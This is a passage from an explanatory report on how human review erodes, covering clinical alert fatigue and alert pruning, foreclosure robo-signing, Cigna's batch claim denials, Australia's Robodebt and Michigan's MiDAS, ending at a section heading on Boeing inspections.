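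The evidence against a gradual loss of attention is weaker, because it comes from only six reminders and from clinicians who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may have become used to reminders in general before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. But clinicians can keep responding to a well-targeted alert for much longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted one genetics-based alert about painkillers 60 to 66 percent of the time in every year from 2020 to 2024, although it appeared more than twice as often by the end.

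### Choosing which alerts to remove

A threshold for override rates can help a hospital identify alerts that need attention, but it is a poor rule for removing them, because the hospital would remove alerts that doctors wrongly ignore along with useless ones. One group of researchers proposed that override rates should not exceed 40 percent, but van der Sijs and colleagues note that the group did not explain the figure.

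Doctors and pharmacists disagree about which alerts can safely be switched off. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed 24 common interaction alerts to 18 doctors and 6 hospital pharmacists. Most wanted some alerts switched off, but no more than 13 of the 24 respondents agreed that any one alert could safely be switched off throughout the hospital. Their knowledge of the drugs varied, and only some departments routinely monitored patients for the effects, so an alert that is superfluous in cardiology may still be needed in surgery.

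At Gunma, the departments responsible for patient safety and medical information chose to remove two alerts that they considered unimportant for safety. One labelled a drug "powerful" and called for no action. The other warned that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription containing seven or more drugs. Together they appeared about 13,000 times a month. Takizawa and colleagues found no rise in the prescribing of powerful drugs after the removal. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. This change was statistically significant, although the researchers wrote in their summary that prescribing did not change significantly. The payment rule was meant to discourage doctors from prescribing too many drugs at once, and the alert may have been helping it do so. The researchers observed no patient harm connected with the alert's removal.

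Hospitals can also choose which alerts to keep by judging how dangerous each drug combination is, regardless of how often doctors override the alert. Researchers at Amsterdam University Medical Center have published a list of combinations for which intensive-care units should keep alerts on, and another of low-risk combinations that need none (Medical Xpress, 2024). Other units can adopt the lists without repeating the work. Because the lists are specific to intensive care, they avoid some of the disagreement that arises when one rule has to serve a whole hospital.

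### Clickbusters at Vanderbilt

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran a program called Clickbusters, in which doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff volunteered to examine individual alerts of all kinds, not only those about drugs. McCoy, Russo and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* that before the program, 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them 1.5 percent of the time. About 43,000 of these appearances were interruptive, meaning the user had to respond, and staff accepted 9.1 percent of those.

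The volunteers followed ten steps. They first established what triggered the alert, how often staff accepted it, and why it was created. They then looked at it from the user's side, for example by examining a random sample of the times it had appeared, and checked it against current medical evidence. They listed possible improvements, including removing the alert, and discussed them with clinical leaders. The last three steps were to change the alert in a development copy of the system, test and release it, and evaluate the result. The procedure includes a recommendation to keep earlier versions so that staff can undo a change.

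Volunteers competed for prizes, including a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards. One prize went to whoever eliminated the most clicks, which could tempt people to remove alerts that did some good. But volunteers also earned points for analyzing an alert and leaving it alone, and the program's sponsors or a clinical committee decided whether to make the proposed changes.

Over two rounds of about three months each, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 as they were. The changes cut the weekly number of alerts by 71,227, or about 15 percent, after an adjustment for changes in how often unmodified alerts appeared during the pandemic. One alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of that reduction. Without it, the reduction would have been about 6 percent. The volunteer who proposed switching it off was a primary care doctor with no certification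 in building alerts.

Interruptions fell by less than the headline suggests. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2022) described all 71,227 eliminated alerts as interruptive, but only about 43,000 interruptive alerts had been appearing each week. At least 28,000 of the eliminated alerts must therefore have been ones that users could ignore without clicking.

McCoy and colleagues reported how often alerts appeared but did not measure patient harm, although they advise reviewers, in the final step of their procedure, to watch related measures of clinical quality. They also did not report acceptance rates after the program, so it is unclear whether staff paid more attention to the remaining alerts. The hospital routinely reconsiders its choices, since its informatics team reviews every alert at least once every two years.

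### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, some alerts disappeared although no one had decided to remove them. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults there. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the count expected from normal periods.

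| Alert | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the alert still used the old one | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | A researcher tried to demonstrate the alert |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 850 days, from 2009 to 2011 | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers graphed the history of every alert |
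| Reminders throughout the system | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained |

Users reported both surges almost at once. During the upgrade fault, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. The missing alerts caused no such complaints, because a doctor who sees no alert normally assumes none is needed. Automation complacency may make this worse if doctors have come to rely on the reminder.

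The number of thyroid alerts fell slowly because patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. The alert was supposed to appear only after a year on the drug, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts declined as new patients replaced old ones. About 29 percent of the expected alerts were missing over the whole period, so a doctor would still have seen the alert from time to time.

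The lead alert stopped completely, in a state where the law requires regular lead testing of children. In 2011 someone removed the mistaken conditions and it started working again. Neither change appears in the log where staff were supposed to record them. When the researchers noticed the gap more than a year later, they had to restore backup tapes to find out what had happened. The 176,708 missing alerts represent far fewer children, because the same alert can appear several times for one child. Wright and colleagues do not report how many children missed a test.

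They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at US hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only 6 had found any by reviewing reports on how alerts were performing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, and because most of the officers relied on users, they had probably missed some faults that users didn't notice. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues found that similar faults recurred across organizations and record systems.

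Hospitals can look for missing alerts by charting how often each alert appears or by testing with fictitious patients who should trigger it. A chart would have exposed the lead fault within days, but it would not have revealed the thyroid fault for a year. Testing is faster, and a researcher happened to discover the thyroid fault while using test patients of this kind. Wright and colleagues recommend monitoring alerts continuously and testing both existing and new ones after every relevant change.

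### Whether attention returns

Switching an alert back on is easy. Staff at Brigham and Women's repaired the thyroid alert the day after they discovered the fault. But an alert restores review only if doctors pay attention to it. Falling override rates might suggest that attention recovers when there are fewer alerts, though the evidence for this is weaker than those rates make it appear.

Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall this much without any change in pharmacists' attention. If pharmacists overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent. To show that attention had improved, the hospital would need to compare how pharmacists responded to the retained alerts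 before and after it removed the others.

A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive-care units offers better evidence, because it counted the drugs that patients received. When the researchers limited interaction alerts to high-risk combinations, staff administered 12 to 14 percent fewer of those combinations, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. However, four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing useful alerts rather than removing useless ones.

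Some hospitals now use machine learning to produce fewer alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes MedGuard, a system that raised alerts for 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 57 percent of the alerts, far more than is usual for rule-based systems. In some of these cases, accepting the alert meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record rather than changing a drug.

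At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, the MedAware system generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the rule-based system before it. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that these alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is probably per alert, in which case doctors made only about 8 percent as many changes in total as they had with the old system. That would be a good result if most of the earlier changes were unnecessary, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether they were.

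After a hospital removes its useless alerts, doctors who had given up on alerts may also take time to notice the improvement, and may go on dismissing the ones that remain. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that staff did not rely on their system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

Machine learning can also suppress alerts based on how each prescriber has responded in the past. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have found this feasible. But a doctor who habitually dismisses an important warning will stop receiving it. The override rate would then fall, and the hospital might take this as a sign of success. Pharmacists could check for this problem by auditing a sample of the suppressed alerts.

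## Signing without reading: foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials

In 2010, it emerged that employees of large US mortgage companies had been swearing to facts they had not checked, in documents that courts used to decide whether people lost their homes. Unlike a doctor who dismisses an alert unread, these employees claimed to have done the check they skipped. The practice became known as robo-signing. HUD OIG's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department, defines it as signing documents automatically without verifying the facts.

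### What the signers swore to

The companies were mortgage servicers, which collect payments on home loans and foreclose when borrowers stop paying. HUD OIG counted 23 states and other jurisdictions where foreclosures went through the courts. Judges there routinely granted summary judgment, a ruling on written evidence without a trial. That evidence often included an affidavit in which a servicer employee swore before a notary that the servicer held the mortgage and the borrower was behind on payments. The employee also swore to have personal knowledge of these facts, which mattered because the judge would hear no witnesses.

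Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled these papers at GMAC Mortgage, later part of Ally Financial. In *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), testimony for a Florida foreclosure case, he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), for a case in Maine, he estimated 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day. Stephan said the documents included deeds and mortgage transfers, though HUD OIG describes them all as affidavits.

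Stephan said that an affidavit for summary judgment took him five to ten minutes. At that pace, 400 documents would take 33 to 67 hours, but an eight-hour day allowed only 72 seconds for each. Either most of the documents took him almost no time or his estimate was too high.

Stephan testified that he looked at the borrower's name and the due date, and compared the loan balance, interest and charges with the company's computer records "in general terms". He did not claim to read the affidavits, did not know whether their other statements were true, and did not check that the exhibits were attached. A notary stamped the affidavits afterward, without Stephan present.

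Eight managers at Chase together signed about 18,000 documents a month, according to *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010). Cottrell, one of the eight, described her review as "more or less signing the document" unless her staff raised a question. Her staff looked up the figures and may have checked them properly, but the person who swore to them did not. Swanson reports in *OIG Audit* that one manager at Bank of America signed 67,908 documents in two years.

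### How the signature lost its meaning

Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007, and servicers did not hire enough people to handle them. The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined 14 servicers in late 2010 and published their findings the following April. Each servicer had begun or pursued between 100 and more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month, depending on its size. Most servicers had too few staff to check documents, and managers put too much emphasis on output and deadlines. Stephan had trained for the job by spending three days beside another team leader, with no written materials.

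Outside law firms drafted the affidavits, which made it easy for each person to assume that someone else had checked them. Stephan testified that his team did not verify the information and that he relied on the lawyers to get it right. But the regulators found that servicers supervised these firms poorly and had no written contract with some of them. When servicers monitored the firms, they often looked at speed and insurance coverage rather than the accuracy of the documents. Some servicers assumed that the investors who owned the loans were supervising the firms.

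For a long time, servicers faced no consequences when their employees signed this way. Courts accepted the affidavits, and servicers' few internal audits missed the basic problems. Even Stephan's testimony in December 2009 had no immediate effect. In June 2010, he said that his way of working had not changed since August 2009 and that he understood it to follow company policy. GMAC did not suspend evictions in the 23 jurisdictions until September 2010.

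GMAC then called the problem a procedural error. In a statement that appears in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company maintained that the affidavits were factually accurate and that its decisions to foreclose were sound. The regulators' findings partly support this. In about 2,800 files from the 14 servicers, regulators found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their loans and that servicers generally had the documents they needed to foreclose. When an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the error was typically under $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower.

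The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. Some borrowers had legal protection as members of the armed forces, some had just filed for bankruptcy, and some had qualified for a trial reduction in their payments. A signer who compared only balances and interest could miss all of these circumstances. Stephan said changes to a loan's terms appeared in the computer system he used, but he did not know whether the affidavits mentioned them.

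The regulators could not estimate how many foreclosures were wrong. They had chosen some files because of complaints and others by judgment, so the sample was not random. They also did not examine each loan's full payment history. A borrower might have fallen behind because a servicer misapplied a payment, or because an employee said on the phone that only delinquent borrowers could get help. In either case, the file could look like an ordinary default.

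### Going back through the files

In April 2011, the regulators ordered the 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors, and to compensate those borrowers. The resulting Independent Foreclosure Review covered foreclosure actions on people's main homes in 2009 and 2010, whether or not the borrower eventually lost the home. Consultants selected some of the files, and borrowers could also request a review of theirs.

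GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) reports that about 4.3 million borrowers were eligible. By December 2012, the consultants were set to review more than 800,000 loans. The regulators wanted them to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, treat similar cases alike at all 14 servicers, and help restore confidence in the mortgage market.

Servicers did not begin writing to borrowers until six months after the orders. Regulators had still not decided what compensation a wronged borrower would get, American Banker reported at the time. Bank executives feared an open-ended bill. GAO found that the regulators delayed the review by repeatedly revising their guidance, and that they left important sampling decisions to the consultants. Some consultants reported working through 16,000 test questions, according to the law firm Goodwin Procter. Borrowers who had asked for a review at the start waited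 nearly a year for any news.

Finding harmed borrowers is a much larger job than estimating how many there are. A random sample of about 1,070 files can measure a servicer's error rate to within three percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. For 14 servicers, that comes to about 15,000 files. But if 5 percent of the 4.3 million borrowers had been harmed, the samples would include only about 750 of the 215,000 victims. To find the rest, the consultants would have to open most of the other files or have a way to tell which ones were likely to contain errors.

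Poor records made this harder. Most servicers had no clear trail linking the figures in an affidavit to their internal records on the day of signing, and some documents existed only at the law firms. Stephan kept no log of what he signed. In its own inquiry at GMAC, HUD OIG asked for 113 files and received 96, after two subpoenas and months of delay. GMAC's lawyers refused to let investigators interview the employees who signed affidavits. When the Justice Department demanded testimony from 18 employees, their lawyers objected that the employees might incriminate themselves.

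In January 2013, 21 months after the orders, regulators ended the review at 11 of the 14 servicers, which accounted for about 90 percent of eligible borrowers. They replaced it with payments that did not depend on whether a borrower had suffered harm. The regulators said they did this to get money to borrowers sooner. GAO did not assess whether this was a good reason, but it found that the regulators had lacked objective measures of how well the review was meeting its goals.

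Two other companies had joined the program by then, and regulators eventually ended the file reviews at all but one of the 16. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the servicers leaving the program had to provide $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, plus $6 billion in other help such as changes to loan terms. The cash averages about $890 per borrower, which is very little for someone who lost a home by mistake, though generous for someone whose foreclosure was correct.

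GMAC was one of the three servicers that did not join the January agreements. Its mortgage business had filed for bankruptcy in May 2012, and in February 2013 it asked the court to treat its obligation to carry out the review as an ordinary unsecured debt, which regulators could not enforce while the bankruptcy continued. A company that skips checks during a crisis may no longer be able to pay for them when they are required later.

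Servicers could start checking new affidavits again by hiring and training people, and the 2011 orders required them to do so. Going back to do the checks they had skipped was much harder. Some of the evidence had never existed on paper, the witnesses had reason to keep quiet, and many of the homes had been sold by the time anyone looked.

### Denials signed in batches

The robo-signers signed documents that other people had prepared, while at the health insurer Cigna, software prepared the decisions and doctors could sign many of them at once. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per case, the work would have taken about 25,000 hours.

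The software looked for tests and treatments that did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for them. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to an extract in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*.

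In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expected the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage rules. Cigna's doctors gave the required sign-off, but they could not have examined the records and rules in 1.2 seconds.

The company had built a process that let doctors sign without looking, so this was not the usual quiet lapse in review. It also had not formally removed review, since the procedure still included the doctor's approval.

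The speed of the denials does not show how many were wrong. If the software applied Cigna's rules correctly and the rules were medically sound, a careful doctor might have denied most of the same claims. Cigna rejects the accusation, covered by PBS, that it used the system to save money at patients' expense. Independent doctors could settle how many denials were wrong by auditing a sample.

Appeals are a poor substitute for such an audit. Insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 percent of them, according to federal data cited by PBS. Former employees quoted in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) said that PxDx dealt mainly with items costing a few hundred dollars, and that Cigna knew many patients would pay such a bill to avoid the trouble of an appeal.

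### Why empty signatures last

The cost rule for review assumes that the organization cares about the harm its errors cause. But an insurer saves money on a wrongful denial unless the patient appeals. If patients appeal 0.2 percent of denied $300 claims and win every time, the insurer pays back an average of 60 cents per denial. Even a few minutes of a doctor's time would cost more than that, so an insurer that considered only its own costs would not pay for a careful review. Servicers were in a similar position until 2010, because borrowers bore most of the harm from bad affidavits.

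An organization in this position might prefer to drop the signature as well, but the law requires it. GSA could ask GAO for permission to audit fewer utility bills, but a servicer would have had to persuade courts or legislatures in 23 jurisdictions to stop requiring sworn evidence. Signing without reading was cheaper, and no one had to justify the change.

The signature also gives other people a reason not to check. The judge could rely on the affiant, who relied on the staff or the lawyers, and the notary's stamp made the document look even more trustworthy. Signing also makes the signer easy to blame if something goes wrong. The headline on GMAC's statement called it an apology for the actions of a "robo-signer", although Stephan had testified that he was following company policy. HUD OIG placed the responsibility on the company, which it said had failed to set up effective controls.

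### When better software gets less scrutiny

The signers at GMAC and Cigna had little to gain from looking closely at what they signed. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* used an experiment with professional recruiters to test whether people check software less as it improves, even when they earn more for being right.

The argument resembles Aghion and Tirole's account of why a boss with capable subordinates investigates less. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter can follow the software's advice or make the effort to check, in which case she always gets the answer right. She checks only if the software is wrong often enough to justify the effort. Suppose that threshold is a 20 percent chance of error. If the software is right 75 percent of the time, she checks every application and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 percent of the time, she accepts its advice and gets 15 percent of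 her decisions wrong. Her choice is sensible for her in both cases, but her employer gets worse decisions with the better software.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, deciding whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international skills survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them either no software or software that was right always, about 85 percent of the time, or about 75 percent of the time, and told those with software how accurate it was. Recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 without feedback.

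Recruiters with the 75 percent software spent more time on each application than those with the 85 percent software and followed the software's advice less often. They also made somewhat better decisions. The difference was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but not on whether they made the right choice. Most of the advantage came from more experienced recruiters.

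Both groups did better than recruiters with no software, and those with perfect software did best. Some popular accounts get this wrong. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick wrote that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

The two imperfect programs differed in accuracy and in how they were made. One was the best entry from an earlier programming study, and the other combined two average entries, so they may have made different kinds of mistakes, some easier for a recruiter to spot. The task also lasted about an hour, too short to show how attention changes over months of routine work. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute revisited the experiment in light of AI agents but did not rerun it.

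Dell'Acqua concludes that employers should judge software by the results people achieve with it, and suggests stronger incentives or tools that keep users engaged. Deliberately choosing worse software to keep reviewers engaged would be risky, because it helps only if they catch the extra errors. Reviewers working at GMAC's pace of 72 seconds a document, or Cigna's 1.2 seconds a claim, would probably have let most of those errors through.

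## Welfare debts and fraud findings issued without a caseworker

Cigna's process still included a doctor's signature, but two governments took the person out of the process. In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began issuing fraud findings by computer. In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began demanding repayment of welfare benefits using a calculation that no one had checked against recipients' actual pay. The Australian scheme became known as Robodebt. Both governments expected to recover money but later had to undo large numbers of decisions.

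### What caseworkers did before Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on those earnings. Employers report pay to the tax office, sometimes only as a yearly total. Before 2015, Human Services compared the two sets of records and picked out about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment looked most likely. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme, a compliance officer then read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these steps.

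An official wrote in a November 2014 email that the latest tax year had produced 260,000 mismatches, of which staff could review about 30,000 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). Another 866,857 from the three previous years were waiting. Human Services proposed to ask everyone in this backlog to explain the difference online. If they did not, software would calculate a debt from the tax data, without asking the employer and usually without involving an officer.

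Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for payment integrity, predicted savings of close to A$1 billion over four years. The 2015 budget put the savings from a wider package at $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from this measure. In the proposal that went to ministers, the backlog accounted for $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 a file. A cabinet committee approved the proposal in March 2015, so this was a formal decision to remove review, but the proposal omitted the new calculation and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

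### How averaging creates a debt

The software divided a person's pay evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, often the whole tax year. Suppose a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then has no work for 13 fortnights and correctly collects $500 in each.

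Her pay for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. A 10 percent penalty brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide real debts. A person who earned $200 every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe $50 for each of those fortnights, but an average of $100 a fortnight is too low to reduce the benefit. But Human Services' own analysis in December 2014 found that averaging increased debts by 13 percent overall.

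### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people got in touch with the department, so officials could expect most debts to rest on averages. They went ahead with the full online system in September 2016 and were soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. The letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. Other recipients logged on and confirmed the annual figure without knowing that the software would then average it.

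By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment, put the final total of unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion. The government had claimed this money from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,070 each, and had collected about $751 million of it.

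### Why the warnings did not stop it

The Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had objected before the scheme began. Its policy staff advised in November 2014 that averaging did not follow the law, which required fortnightly assessment, and that the debts could be wrong. One of its lawyers gave a similar opinion in December. Human Services staff who discussed the risk of inaccurate debts with their department's lawyers came to believe that internal reviews and appeals would deal with it. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director at Human Services who objected to the lack of testing.

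Within months of the full launch, newspapers reported wrong debts and a young man's suicide. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced wrong figures. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry.

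Social Services then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who cited no legislation or case law but considered averaging acceptable "as a last resort". When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the objection. The Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), criticized technical faults but did not question whether averaging was legal. The system resumed, and ministers cited the report as proof that it was lawful.

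The Ombudsman also considered how often people who received a letter turned out to owe nothing. According to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*, this happened about 20 percent of the time, similar to the rate when officers did the work. But the figure included only people who managed to explain the mismatch. Someone who owed nothing but never saw the letter still counted as a debtor, so the figure did not measure how many debts were wrong. Checking a sample of debts against employers' pay records could have measured that.

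Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal who examined individual debts correctly rejected averaging, in about 29 decisions by the end of May 2017. Human Services recalculated the debt in each case but did not appeal, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department did not have the advice finalized. As late as April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

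Two recipients finally forced a decision by going to the Federal Court. In the first case, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero instead of defending averaging, hoping to end the case. But it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not prove a debt. On November 19, the minister announced that the department would no longer rely solely on averages. The government conceded the second case eight days later.

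The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred neither for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

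Some recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the points where warnings had stalled. Officials should have draft legal advice completed within three months of receiving it, or record why they did not. Senior officials should hear about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, and managers should respond to concerns from frontline staff. The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and set aside $22 million over four years to carry them out, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

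### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, after the recession (University of Michigan, 2024). The state's auditor then estimated that undetected overpayments and fraud had cost $260 million (Michigan Public, 2011). In October 2013, the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The system cost $47 million, and a state document said it was designed to run "without human intervention" (FOX 17, *State audit shows UIA computer failures*, 2016). It replaced human adjudicators, and the state laid off many of the agency's staff.

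In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's pay evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did over a year, and flagged weeks in which the result conflicted with the person's claim. They said it then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. An Australian who did not reply got a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty, while people in Michigan faced fines that could reach tens of thousands of dollars.

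The software ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, and falsely accused about 20,000 people, Government Technology reports. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) counts 53,633 fraud cases and reports that the state re-examined some of them and found 93 percent of those wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to findings the computer made. If the 20,000 false accusations were 93 percent of the re-examined cases, the state re-examined about 21,500, so some accounts are mistaken in applying the rate to all 53,633.

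The state auditor had already found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal are not a random sample, but the error rate in their cases was nearly the same as in the state's own review. Many others missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly.

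### How each government reversed course

Michigan stopped issuing findings by computer alone after 22 months, as complaints and news coverage mounted and before the auditor reported on the system. That fall, the agency said employees would double-check the software's findings (FOX 17, 2016). Australia took more than four years to stop after its scheme began in July 2015, and did so only when it was about to lose in court.

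Compensation took far longer in both places. People in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a settlement. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million later that year. In July 2020, Australia began refunding the debts it had collected, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a further $112 million. After an appeal, the court approved another $475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

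Recipients suffered first, through payments they did not owe, damaged health and, in some cases, suicide. Taxpayers then paid to repair the harm. The New Daily (2026) puts the cost to the Australian government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the $1.7 billion it had hoped to save. That total is close to the sum of the canceled debts and the settlements, so most of it is probably money the government was never owed.

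Neither agency could simply return to its old way of working. Michigan had laid off many staff, and in September 2014 older cases already made up a third of the agency's workload. In Australia, so many people needed help with the online system that Human Services brought in large numbers of workers on short-term contracts or from labour-hire firms. These workers could answer questions but did not necessarily know how to investigate a debt as the earlier officers had.

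### An unsound rule, and no one to notice it

A person applying Robodebt's rule would have produced the same debts, though the scheme is often described as a failure of automation. In 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services staff ran a version of the scheme by hand, and they too relied on the tax data when a recipient did not respond. Under the declarations that Murphy approved in 2021, a debt is invalid if the government relied only on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person earned a steady income. The declarations do not mention automation, and a caseworker's signature would not have made such a debt valid.

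Before 2015, officers sometimes used averages, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings. The officer's duty to look for better evidence, and power to demand it from employers, protected recipients. The two faults are easy to confuse because the government removed the officer and the search for evidence at the same time.

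An officer reading the file might still have caught other kinds of error, such as jobs the software counted twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. In Michigan, about 28,000 further fraud findings involved some human work, and their error rate was lower, though still significant. The comparison is only suggestive because the agency did not assign cases to people or software at random.

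Putting officers back while keeping the savings target would not have been enough either. If a proper investigation took two hours, 20,000 letters a week would have required more than 1,000 full-time officers. A tenth of that number would have had about 12 minutes per file, too little to obtain pay records from an employer. They would have had to use averages or sign without looking, as the mortgage companies' employees did.

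The target was based on the assumption that the backlog held as much money as the number of mismatches suggested. The Royal Commission thought that the 20,000 or so files officers had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money. If so, restoring real investigations would have meant giving up much of the expected saving.

Michigan later had more cases than the available staff could decide. The agency kept MiDAS but closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals from 2020 to 2022 after a manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. In December 2022, about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, and the agency had paid nothing in nearly 80 percent of them.

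## Aircraft inspections removed and brought back at Boeing

The people whom Robodebt and MiDAS wrongly accused had little power to bring caseworkers back. When Boeing began dropping inspections in its aircraft factories, the inspectors' union and the company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), got many of them restored, but it took years.

### Two layers of checking

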